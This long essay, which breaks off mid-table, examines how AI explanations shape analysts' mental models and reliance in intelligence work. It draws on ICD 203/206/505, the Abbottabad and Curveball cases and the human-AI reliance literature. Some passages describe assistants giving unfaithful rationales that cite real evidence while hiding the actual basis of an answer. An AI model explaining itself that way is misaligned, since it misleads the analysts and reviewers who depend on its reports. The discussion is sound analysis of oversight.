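# Explanations, Mental Models and Appropriate Reliance on AI Assistants in Intelligence Analysis and Other High-Stakes Analytic Work

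## Intelligence analysis, AI assistants and the terms of the question

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning incomplete and often unreliable information about foreign governments, armed groups and other actors into judgments for people who have to make decisions. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes it as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect the enemy's missiles in person, so they rely on an intelligence service to gather the information and interpret it. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) lists the analysts' tasks as forming judgments, preparing forecasts and generating insights.

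Analysts have begun to delegate some of their own work to AI systems, which now flag objects in satellite images, search and summarise reports, and help with drafts. Many of these systems also explain their output. An explanation, in the broad sense, is anything a system shows to account for an output or an action, such as a highlighted patch of an image, a list of sources, a paragraph of reasons or a percentage. Developers hope that explanations will help people use the systems well. They do so only if they give the analyst an accurate picture of when the system fails, and if that picture improves her decisions. An explanation can also do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing.

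### From question to decision

The search for Osama bin Laden is a convenient case because so much of the argument became public. In the spring of 2011, the question was whether the al-Qaeda leader was living in a particular compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) examine the debate in detail in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. They note that a yes-or-no question like this one is the simplest kind to assign a probability to, and that analysts can break an open question, such as where he is living, into a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each location.

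Analysts must then consider their sources, which differ in how much they can establish. Detainees at Guantanamo Bay had supplied a courier's pseudonym, and CIA operatives located the man in August 2010 and followed him to the compound, according to doc.surf's encyclopaedia entry *Manhunt for Osama bin Laden*. Neither the pseudonym nor the pursuit showed that bin Laden was in the house. Analysts also have to judge whether a source is honest. Nearly all the American information on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), published by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, takes the case from a commission that reported to the president in 2005. IARPA adds that officials discounted or ignored contrary evidence and did not tell policymakers about the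 signs of fabrication.

The analyst then lists rival hypotheses and asks which of them the evidence can distinguish. Much of the evidence pointing to bin Laden was also consistent with other occupants, such as a different high-profile terrorist, a drug dealer or a reclusive rich man. Evidence that fits all of these equally well does not help the analyst choose between them, however suggestive it looks.

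At some point an analyst has to commit to a judgment and say how likely it is. The CIA's team leader put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound as high as 95 percent. The senior CIA official Michael Morell said 60, most people were near 80, and some went down to 40 or even 30. President Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the range was less confusing than it seemed. If a reader has two estimates, 40 and 80 percent, and no reason to prefer either, the chance to act on is their average, ½ × 40 + ½ × 80 = 60 percent. Anyone who treats the pair as meaning something lower is implicitly giving the lower estimate more weight.

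Analysts distinguish how likely an event is from their confidence in the estimate, which is how sound its basis is. American analysts state the two separately under *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that governs their products. The two are not wholly independent, because near-certainty needs a strong basis. The National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) gives the invented example of a forecast, held with low confidence, that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, and calls the combination nonsensical.

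Colleagues and superiors then review the judgment. The Abbottabad question went through roughly 40 intelligence reviews, and near the end Obama convened a "red team" of experts to take a fresh look at the evidence. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the team had greater doubts, mainly because its members did not believe bin Laden would risk having so many visitors. Obama, as the reader of the analysis, had to act on it or wait for more. He ordered the raid, and three days later US forces found bin Laden in the compound.

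Most readers see far less of the argument than Obama did. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* criticizes finished documents for usually leaving out the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases she weighed. Policymakers therefore already take advice whose reasoning they mostly cannot see, and an analyst who takes advice from a machine is in much the same position one step earlier in the process.

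### Three kinds of AI help

A classifier sorts, detects or counts. In June 2025 Maxar (2025), a satellite imagery company, announced a contract to supply the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the American government, with automated detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many set locations. NGA uses the detections to count objects at each site and to spot trends and anomalies. Maxar must deliver them within hours of taking the image, according to Taylor's *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (2025). NGA also runs its own detection system, Maven, which speeds up the search for objects and has already produced detections in large volumes, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), which argues for faster adoption, divides the uses of such systems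 into change detection, which picks out departures from a known baseline, and the monitoring of objects over time. SCSP calls the technology mature, which may be right, but a mature detector still gets some images wrong, and the analyst needs to know which. She can usually check easily by looking at the picture and counting the objects herself.

Checking is harder with a tool that retrieves and summarises reports. An analyst preparing a brief on a port might ask for everything the agencies have reported about it in 90 days and receive forty documents and a one-page summary. She can compare a sentence of the summary with the report behind it, but she can't tell from the results whether the search missed a report. Context can also be lost before the tool runs. Daniel Suitor, an engineer at a firm that builds AI systems for intelligence agencies, describes in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel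 Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* an analyst who pastes only the body of a report into such a system. Her reviewer doesn't know what she left out. Suitor has a commercial interest in these systems, but the problem he describes seems plausible. If the warning about a source's honesty is in a header that nobody copied, the summary may present a source like Curveball no differently from any other.

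The third kind is an assistant built on a language model, a system that produces text in response to instructions. It may draft, criticise a draft, or work as an agent, taking several steps without a person directing each one, such as searching, reading the results and searching again. The CIA plans to put assistants for drafting, verifying findings and identifying trends into all its analysis platforms, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The clearest public model of a tool that tests conclusions is IARPA's *REASON*, a research programme that opened to bids in 2023. The analyst writes the report, and the software looks for evidence she has not considered, including evidence against her conclusions. It also points out strengths and weaknesses in her reasoning, much as a grammar checker marks sentences. IARPA planned nearly four years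 of development and assigned a separate team to test whether analysts' reports improve. To check such a suggestion, an analyst has to redo part of the thinking herself, which takes far more work than counting railcars.

### What an explanation can show

All these kinds of systems can come with explanations, and people use the word "explanation" for very different displays. The table lists these displays by the question each can help a user answer.

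| Explanation | What the user sees | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | A heat map over the pixels that most affected a count | What in this input drove this output? |
| Similar examples | Past images most like this one, with the correct counts | What was the right answer in cases like this? |
| Cited evidence | Links from a summary's sentences to passages in reports | Where does this claim come from, and does the source support it? |
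| Verbal rationale | A paragraph of reasons in ordinary language | What argument is there for this answer? |
| Stated uncertainty | "70 percent" beside a detection | How often should answers with this mark be right? |
| General description of failures | "Undercounts when there is snow on the ground" | On what kinds of case should I expect errors? |
| Log of actions | The searches an agent ran and the files it opened | What did the system do, and where did it not look? |

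*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a long review for the American defence research agency DARPA, stresses the difference between local explanations, which concern a single output, and global ones, which concern how a system behaves in general. Every entry in the table is local except the description of failures. That is also the only entry that directly shows a user the system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. With the other entries, the user has to infer the boundary. For example, a heat map that highlights a shadow is a useful warning only to someone who notices that it is a shadow.

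Verbal rationales need particular care because a language model can produce a good argument for an answer that it reached in some other way. A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and a reader cannot judge that from the quality of the prose.

Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2016), which showed that a learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation. A reviewer who has to vouch for a claim, for example, wants the source passage and would have no use for a heat map. Mueller and colleagues also accept that explanations are partly meant to persuade, but hold that persuasion should follow only from an understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it can make. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, cites earlier research in which persuasive explanations gave people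 mental models that led them to rely on a system too much or trust it too little.

### Trust, reliance and the error boundary

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A classifier counts the bombers on an airfield from one satellite image each morning. Over 100 mornings, its count is right on all 80 with bare ground and wrong on all 20 with snow. The analyst who receives the counts does not know this at the start.

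The analyst's mental model is her set of working beliefs about how the classifier behaves, especially when it will be right or wrong. Disciplines define the term differently, as *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) notes, and some definitions include the user's whole understanding of how a system works internally. The narrower definition is useful because researchers can test it. Mueller and colleagues recommend asking people to predict what the system will do and then interviewing them. If the analyst sees snow and predicts, before the count arrives, that it will be wrong, she knows where the error boundary is, even if she knows nothing about neural networks. If she thinks the classifier fails when the aircraft are small, her model is wrong, however much she has read about the technology.

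Trust is the analyst's attitude towards the classifier, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether she follows, rejects or checks its count. The two often go together, but not always, so a trust questionnaire can give the wrong idea of how much an analyst relies on the classifier. She may rate it highly and still recount every image by hand, because her office requires a human count or because one mistake would be too serious to risk. Another analyst may think the classifier is poor but pass its figures on anyway, because 400 images are in the queue and the deadline is an hour away.

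Reliance is appropriate when she follows the count on bare ground and sets it aside in snow. Passing on a count made in snow is overreliance, and throwing out a correct one is underreliance. How often she accepts counts does not show which of these she is doing. Suppose she accepts the 80 counts from bare ground and discards the 20 from snow, while a colleague accepts 80 at random and discards the rest. On average, the colleague passes on 64 right counts and 16 wrong ones, and discards 16 right ones. Both accept equally often, but only she can tell right advice from wrong, an ability called discrimination, which formal measures of reliance build on. A reported increase or decrease in reliance can therefore be for the better or the worse, depending on which answers people started or stopped accepting. This applies to the earlier experiments summarized in *Presenting Large Language Models as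 Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), in which explanations could raise reliance and stated uncertainty could lower it.

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answer is right. The classifier's counts are correct on 80 of the 100 mornings, so it is overconfident if it attaches 95 percent to every count. If it attaches 80 percent to every count, it is perfectly calibrated over those mornings, but its confidence doesn't help the analyst decide which counts to discard. The analyst is herself well calibrated if she is right about eight times in ten when she feels 80 percent sure.

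### Other work with the same difficulty

Secrecy prevents researchers from studying most intelligence work, so much of the useful evidence comes from other fields. These include medical diagnosis, financial analysis, fact-checking and risk screening, such as assessing defendants before trial or families that a child protection office might investigate. As in intelligence analysis, people in these fields have to make judgments before the evidence is complete, and those judgments have serious consequences, often for someone else.

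These fields differ in how soon anyone learns whether a judgment was right. A biopsy can show within days whether a radiologist's reading was correct, and an earnings forecast can be checked against the company's quarterly report. Feedback on risk screening is slower, and it is incomplete because a court that detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned for trial. Feedback is usually worse still in intelligence. Some forecasts concern events years away, and when a predicted attack doesn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong or the warning may have led the attackers to call it off.

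The Abbottabad raid showed that bin Laden was there, but not whether 60 or 95 percent had been the better estimate, since one outcome is compatible with both. To tell them apart, someone has to score many forecasts. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, in a volume from the National Academies, argued that the intelligence agencies had not achieved the kind of feedback that drives better forecasting, and that without a numerical measure of accuracy they could not judge whether new analytic tools were useful. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, applied a method for scoring verbally imprecise forecasts to a small sample of ten open-source products, including the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates, and found the forecasts reasonably calibrated. According to the paper, when experts in other complex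 fields review their own work without such measurement, they frequently draw lessons that are measurably wrong.

Analysts also wait longest for results in the cases where they most need them. According to *Limits of Prediction*, a CIA-published article, analysts do quite well when they extrapolate from the present with sound technique, but struggle to foresee a break from the norm. Such breaks are rare, so an analyst could work with an AI system for years and see only a handful of cases that show whether it fails to foresee them.

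## What analytic standards require of an explanation

Intelligence agencies may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, so American agencies judge analysis largely by checking how analysts handled their sources, reasoning and doubts. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the standards they use to the faulty 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft. ODNI first issued the standards, as ICD 203, in 2007 and replaced that version in January 2015.

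The 2015 standards are still in force. ODNI has since made technical amendments to its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, but these deal with annual training and with the ombuds, an official who hears complaints about biased or politicised analysis. The companion directive on sourcing, ICD 206, also dates from January 2015. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no later version, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the amendments to ICD 203. An archived official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, carries a notice that all such policies are under review. Even so, the Defense Intelligence Agency tells analysts to follow ICD 203 in its new guidance on judging an army's will to fight, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*.

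ICD 203 contains nine tradecraft standards. The first four require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. The other five call for relevance to the reader, clear argument, an account of any change from earlier judgments, accuracy, and effective visual material. McMahon points out that the directive has no explicit provision on technology. In January 2025, ODNI's ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, linked the standards to AI by requiring agencies to design and deploy it, "when relevant", so that staff can meet ICD 203 and ICD 206. Even an explanation that an analyst likes is therefore inadequate if it leaves her unable to meet those standards in her own report.

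### Sources

An analyst has to identify the sources behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their credibility, such as a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) gives the details. The analyst adds a numbered endnote each time the text cites a source directly, or a specific judgment, alternative or confidence level depends on one. The note names the originator, gives enough detail for a reader to find the document, and should lead to the most original source that presents the information in usable form. A source descriptor, preferably in the main text, describes what affects that source's credibility. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the source base that covers its strengths and weaknesses, the most important sources, and those that corroborate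 or contradict each other.

A summarising tool that links its sentences to reports only partly meets these standards. Suppose it writes that a ship unloaded missiles at a port, with links to three reports. The analyst can find the reports, but she still doesn't know whether the informant saw the missiles or heard about them secondhand, or whether all three reports rely on the same informant. A tool that included the source descriptor with the claim would help her much more. In the case of Curveball, the informant who made up claims about mobile weapons plants, one sentence about his reliability would have helped analysts more than links to his reports.

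ICD 206 also requires the agency to keep a record of sources that change or disappear, and to keep it for at least a year. ODNI gives a chat session transcript as one example, which in 2015 presumably meant a conversation between people. A language model's answer raises the same problem, since the same question can produce a different answer later. According to Federal News Network, ODNI signed a newer standard in December 2024 on citing public and commercial data, which covers services powered by AI. ODNI released it the following March (ODNI, 2025). In a secondary summary, Pangea Research describes it as the only American intelligence standard written specifically for open-source work, and contrasts it with the two older directives, which contain no instructions on documenting the use of AI tools.

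### Uncertainty

For likelihood, analysts must choose their words from one of two parallel sets, each tied to the same ranges.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
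| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. Analysts must also explain why a judgment is uncertain and how much it depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they name indicators, which are developments that would make them more or less certain.

Analysts can easily misuse an AI system's "confidence score". In machine learning, the term usually means the probability that the system attaches to its own answer, so it is closer to likelihood than to analytic confidence. Suppose the airfield classifier attaches 95 percent to every count. An analyst who copies the score will write that there are "almost certainly" twelve bombers. The classifier's overall record supports 80 percent, on the border between "likely" and "very likely", and in snow its counts are always wrong. Neither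 number measures how good the basis for her judgment is. If she has a single hazy image of an airfield whose owner is known for putting out decoys, her analytic confidence should be low whatever the score.

An analyst can't treat the word "likely" in a language model's draft as an estimate unless someone has told the model to use the ICD 203 scale and has checked that the events it calls likely happen between 55 and 80 percent of the time. Otherwise, she has to supply the number herself.

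### Red lights and evasive driving

The third tradecraft standard requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. Assumptions are "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgments are conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption if the argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the information, and they should explain what it would mean for the judgment if the assumption were false.

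McMahon, a senior US government analyst who wrote as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, works out what a generative AI tool would have to do so that its user could meet this standard. In his hypothetical case, a surveillance team reports that a man suspected of espionage drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. A tool that condenses this to "drove evasively" has replaced three observations with an interpretation. McMahon wants the tool to give the observations first, with exact quotations and citations, so that the analyst can look them up.

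Only then may the tool add that such driving can indicate counter-surveillance, an attempt to spot or shake off watchers. It must also cite a source that defines counter-surveillance or gives examples of it. The analyst can then check two claims that a single adjective would have hidden: that the man ran the lights, and that people who fear they are being followed drive this way.

McMahon then adds another surveillance report, which establishes that someone else was driving. The observations about the car are still true, but the judgment about the suspect no longer holds because it depended on an assumption about who was driving. A usable tool has to revise its conclusion when the new report arrives and stop using the old assumption elsewhere in the project. This is hard for an assistant that drafts a long paper in pieces, since sentences that never mention the car may depend on the false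 assumption.

The fourth tradecraft standard concerns alternatives. McMahon's tool must offer plausible rival explanations, hold them to the same rules on evidence and assumptions, and explain why each is less persuasive than the main judgment. In the surveillance case, a drunk driver would also run red lights and go the wrong way down a street, so the three observations do little to distinguish espionage from drunk driving. A better indicator would be that the man drives this way only on days when he meets a particular diplomat. ODNI wants products to include such indicators. They are probably the most useful thing an assistant could add, because they give the analyst something to look for.

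McMahon picked these two standards because they could be tested with a simple tool and a sample set of documents. His paper recommends that experiment and gives criteria for it. Two of the criteria look too easy to meet. He requires judgments and alternatives to be plausible, but language models readily produce fluent, plausible text even when they are wrong. He also requires fidelity to the source document, which doesn't protect against omission. Suppose the surveillance log also records that the driver picked up a woman in labour and took her to hospital. A tool could leave out this line and still quote and cite everything else perfectly. The analyst would catch the omission only if she read the log herself.

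### Support for a claim and an account of the system

McMahon also wants AI tools for analysts to follow four principles of explainable AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement and technical standards. In his paraphrase:

1. The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
2. Individual users can understand its explanations.
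3. The explanations correctly reflect the process that generated the output.
4. The system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The list covers both showing what supports a conclusion and explaining how the system reached it, two duties that people easily confuse. ICD 203 is mostly about support, while the third NIST principle requires an explanation to be faithful to the system's process. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an assistant calls the suspect's driving evasive because the file is labeled "espionage", but cites the red lights as its reason. The explanation is unfaithful, but the red lights are real and the analyst can use them. Another assistant might accurately report that it based its answer on one document, even though that document is forged.

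When the analyst can check a single claim, she mainly needs the evidence for it, since her reader wants to know about the driver, not the assistant. How the assistant reached its answer matters when she has too many outputs to check and must decide which to accept unchecked. An assistant that finds evasive driving in every file labelled "espionage" will mislead her in the next case, where the evidence may be thinner, and the passages it quotes about red lights would not warn her of this. *Tests of the models themselves* can establish how often such explanations are unfaithful, which is a separate question from whether the cited evidence is good.

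The fourth principle comes closest to describing the error boundary, but it works only if the designers know the conditions in which the system fails, or if the system's confidence drops in those conditions. The airfield classifier reports 95 percent confidence in its counts in snow, so a rule that withheld counts below 90 percent confidence would not withhold those counts.

McMahon argues that analysts are unlikely to trust AI tools or use them successfully unless they can understand and explain how the results came about. This seems too strong if it refers to a tool's inner workings. An analyst can rely on a satellite camera without being able to explain its optics, so long as somebody has tested it and she knows what it can't capture. ICD 505 assigns much of that testing to the agencies. ODNI requires them to audit their AI for performance, check for unexpected shifts in it and record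 each model in a registry, and staff must understand the appropriate use of each system they work with. An audit showing that a model makes errors in snow would help the airfield analyst more than a year of heat maps. However, only ICD 505's risk management rules apply to unmodified AI that is free to the public and used on the same terms, if the use is otherwise lawful. An analyst who consults an ordinary free chatbot may therefore get none of this help, although her report must still meet ICD 203.

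### Deception, secrecy and rare events

Unlike tumours on a radiologist's scan, people under surveillance try to fool the analyst. A contributor to War on the Rocks (2026) describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's surveillance feeds. One role-player lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. He no longer matched what the system had learned, so it ranked his feed below more confident matches. Even an accurate explanation of those matches would not have helped analysts find him, because nobody was looking at his feed. This is one anecdote from an exercise, but any explanation that covers only what the system shows has the same weakness.

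Planted evidence causes a different problem. A document forged by a hostile service can be relevant, correctly quoted and easy to retrieve, so it can pass McMahon's tests of fidelity and replicability, and a faithful account of the system's reasoning would point to it. Someone has to ask who wrote the document and why. ICD 206 includes "possible denial and deception" among the factors in a source descriptor for this reason. Explanations can also help the deceiver. A hostile service that obtained the list of features a detector uses to flag a missile launcher would know what to hide and what to fake.

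To protect secrets, agencies remove evidence from explanations before they reach the reader. They take the sourcing out of products intended for public release, and ODNI lets them modify it or, if necessary, remove it in versions for readers with lower clearances. Those readers may get an endnote containing only an identifier for a document they aren't allowed to open. An AI model can also reveal classified data it has been exposed to. Where that is a reasonable possibility, ICD 505 assigns the model's output the highest classification of any data the model has been exposed to, unless existing rules give staff grounds to mark it differently. Analysts may therefore have to remove cited passages, the easiest kind of explanation to check. The prose argument can remain, but a reader who has only that can judge little except how well it reads.

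When an event is rare, most alarms from even a good warning system can be false, and the system's explanations may not help analysts tell which are real. Suppose a system monitors military sites for signs of a coming attack. Over 2,000 site-weeks, there are real preparations in 10. The system detects 9 of them and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other 1,990, or about 100. The probability that a given alarm is real is therefore 9 / (9 + 100), or about 8 percent. Each alarm comes with an explanation that lists fuel trucks, cancelled leave and extra radio traffic. False alarms come with much the same list, because fuel trucks and cancelled leave are what trigger the alarm. Although the list is accurate each time, the ICD 203 term for the likelihood that the preparations are real is "very unlikely."

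To do better, the analyst would have to learn which combinations of signs indicate real preparations, and she has at most nine examples to learn from. A doctor who sees hundreds of biopsy results can discover that a certain kind of convincing explanation often accompanies mistakes. With so little feedback, the analyst depends much more on tests other people have run on cases with known answers.

### Owning the judgment

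Under ICD 505, staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace its recommendations. ODNI also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operations, security or the protection of sources prevent it.

McMahon had proposed a stricter rule seven months earlier. He wanted ICD 203 to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The version of ICD 203 in force has no such clause. Accountability lets an agency assign blame, but a person can be accountable for a judgment she couldn't explain. Under McMahon's wording, a supervisor could test before the report goes out whether the analyst can explain her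 judgment. He also proposed a standing working group on AI and the standards, and a "pre-mortem" in which one committee invents scenarios for the use of AI in analysis and another works out how each could end in an intelligence failure.

It can be hard for analysts to disclose how AI influenced their work. The first tradecraft standard already requires them to describe their methodologies, and McMahon thinks this could cover a note on the role of AI. But he points out that an analyst may not know that an AI tool sorted the documents before she searched them. Influence on her thinking is even harder to record. If she reads an assistant's draft, closes it and writes her own paper along the same lines, the main idea may have come from the assistant even though she wrote every word. Marking machine-written sentences would miss this. Keeping her prompts and the draft would let a reviewer compare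 them with her paper, but the reviewer would have much more to read.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further, proposing that a searchable, auditable log of the work, including the hypotheses the analyst considered, replace the finished report as the product. It argues that AI makes this feasible by easing the pressure of scale that forced analysts to condense their work. A log would certainly help an investigator after a failure. It is less clear that a busy official would read one, and it would be misleading wherever the AI's record of its reasoning was unfaithful.

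Practitioners have made related arguments in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Martin, who describes intelligence as delegation, separates the sensing that decision-makers hand over from the sense-making. This distinction is also useful for AI. A detector that counts railcars takes over some of the sensing, and a good test record may be enough for an analyst to rely on it. An assistant that drafts an assessment takes over some of the sense-making, and a test record is not enough because the analyst will have to defend the argument herself when a policymaker questions it.

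In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. In his account, nobody intends this, and it rarely shows up as an immediate error, which makes the claim hard to test. It is an argument rather than a finding, but the mechanism is easy to imagine. A neat page with citations passes review faster than a paragraph admitting that the evidence is too thin to support a judgment, and an assistant can produce the neat page whether or not the evidence is sufficient. The contributor to War on the Rocks describes a later stage of the same decline, in which staff in operations centres say "The AI already checked that" and confirm only that the system has checked the target.

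### Good form and accuracy

ODNI requires agencies to review their products regularly, using the ICD 203 standards as the core criteria. A reviewer can rate sourcing and argument on the day the report appears, but the directive allows for assessing accuracy, the eighth tradecraft standard, "when all necessary information is available", which may be years later or never. It is therefore tempting to assume that well-presented reasoning is also more accurate. McMahon approvingly cites Welton Chang's work for distinguishing adherence to tradecraft standards from analytic performance. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, which supports preserving and modernising tradecraft, warns that tradecraft can become a "performative" exercise.

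There is a reasonable case for structured methods. Sherman Kent and Richards Heuer, whom The Cipher Brief credits with much of modern tradecraft, knew that analysts are as prone to bias as anyone else, and wanted them to show their work. Heuer's best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This should make it harder for the analyst to stop after finding support for a favourite hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis, as much of the evidence about Abbottabad did, is easy to spot because it has the same mark in every column.

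The table's result depends on the judgments entered in it. Before reading three reports that a country has built mobile weapons laboratories, an analyst puts the probability at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. She thinks each report is three times as likely to appear if the laboratories exist as if they don't. If the reports are independent, she multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and gets 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If all three repeat one informant, they count as one report, and the odds rise only to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If the informant would have told the same story whether or not the laboratories existed, the reports are not evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 25 percent.

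On the ICD 203 scale, these three answers are "very likely", "roughly even chance" and "unlikely". The same well-ordered paper, with three endnotes and a section on alternatives, could accompany any of them. But the format can help a reviewer find the mistake. If the endnotes lead to the most original source, as ICD 206 recommends, a reviewer who follows all three will arrive at the same man. This is a good reason to use structure as an aid to review, but it doesn't show that analysts who use a structured technique reach more accurate conclusions. That should be tested in experiments in which analysts are scored on problems with known answers.

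Language models have made a report's adherence to the expected form weaker evidence of careful thought. When an analyst had to write the section on alternatives herself, its presence was some evidence that she had thought about them. An assistant can now write that section in seconds, with the approved vocabulary and endnotes, even if nobody has considered the alternatives. A reviewer who wants to know whether the analyst has weighed them will learn more by asking her what would change her mind than by reading the section.

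## Theory: from explanation to mental model to decision

Developers who add explanations to an AI system usually hope to improve decisions indirectly, by improving what users believe about the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) hypothesizes that good, satisfying explanations help users develop a good mental model of the system, which helps them trust it appropriately and perform well with it.

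An explanation changes an analyst's mental model of the system, and she uses that model to predict where the system is likely to err. Her prediction guides how much she relies on the system, which affects how many of her final judgments are right. Suppose the airfield classifier, which miscounts bombers in snow, shows a heat map with each count. On a few snowy mornings, the map highlights snowdrifts beside the runway instead of aircraft. The analyst concludes that snow confuses the classifier. The next time it snows, she expects a wrong count, so she counts the bombers herself and reports the right number.

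### How each step can fail

The explanation may not improve her mental model. Hoffman and colleagues warn that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model, for example by giving the user too much detail or no way to ask questions. People also use "knowledge shields", arguments that let them keep an oversimplified mental model. An analyst who believes that the classifier fails only on small aircraft can blame a blurred image when it miscounts large ones.

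An explanation can also be true but omit what the user most needs to know. In a medical example from *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022), a chart shows a doctor which symptoms mattered most to a predicted diagnosis, but not that the system had little training data on patients like this one. Kaur and colleagues also propose that people who have a plausible explanation are not inclined to look for the accurate one. This is a believable conjecture about AI users, derived from a theory of how people in organisations make sense of surprises.

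Even with an excellent mental model, a user cannot predict errors that have no pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. When all of a system's errors are random, a user does best to follow it every time if it is more accurate than she is on average, and never if it is less accurate. The airfield classifier's errors are systematic, which is why learning about snow helps a user predict them.

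An analyst who does foresee an error may still report the count because she has no time to check it. If she sets the count aside, she still has to find the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI system that is right only 10 percent of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. Both always know whether the system is right, and when it is wrong they classify the image themselves. Avery's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent. They are equally good at spotting the system's errors, but Blake gets nearly half the images wrong. Similarly, if snow hides the bombers from the airfield analyst too, she may know the count is wrong and be unable to correct it.

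### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand mechanisms better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Across several variations, participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated themselves more on causal mechanisms than on facts such as national capitals, on the plots of films or on procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have found the illusion in experts and children too.

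One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, and wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, easy access to search engines and AI may worsen the illusion, because people may mistake what they could look up for what they know, or a shallow explanation for a deep one.

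The analyst may therefore finish reading about the classifier feeling strongly that she understands it, but with no better idea of when it fails. A satisfaction questionnaire would record that feeling, since Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users *feel* they understand. They also report that asking people to set out their reasoning can correct this overestimate of their understanding, so the analyst could write down when she expects the classifier to be wrong before using it. But Rozenblit and Keil studied beliefs about how things work, and their findings may not apply to beliefs about when things fail. A person may have no idea how a zipper works and still know that it jams when fabric gets caught in it.

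### Testing a mental model

Hoffman and colleagues compare several ways to find out what a user believes. Four of them would work for the airfield classifier.

| Method | What the analyst does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task | Looks at new images, predicts the classifier's result, and gives her confidence and reasons | Researchers need a good rationale for choosing the images |
| Glitch detector | Looks for mistakes in a description of how the classifier works | Researchers have to plant the mistakes, and knowledge shields can stop her noticing them |
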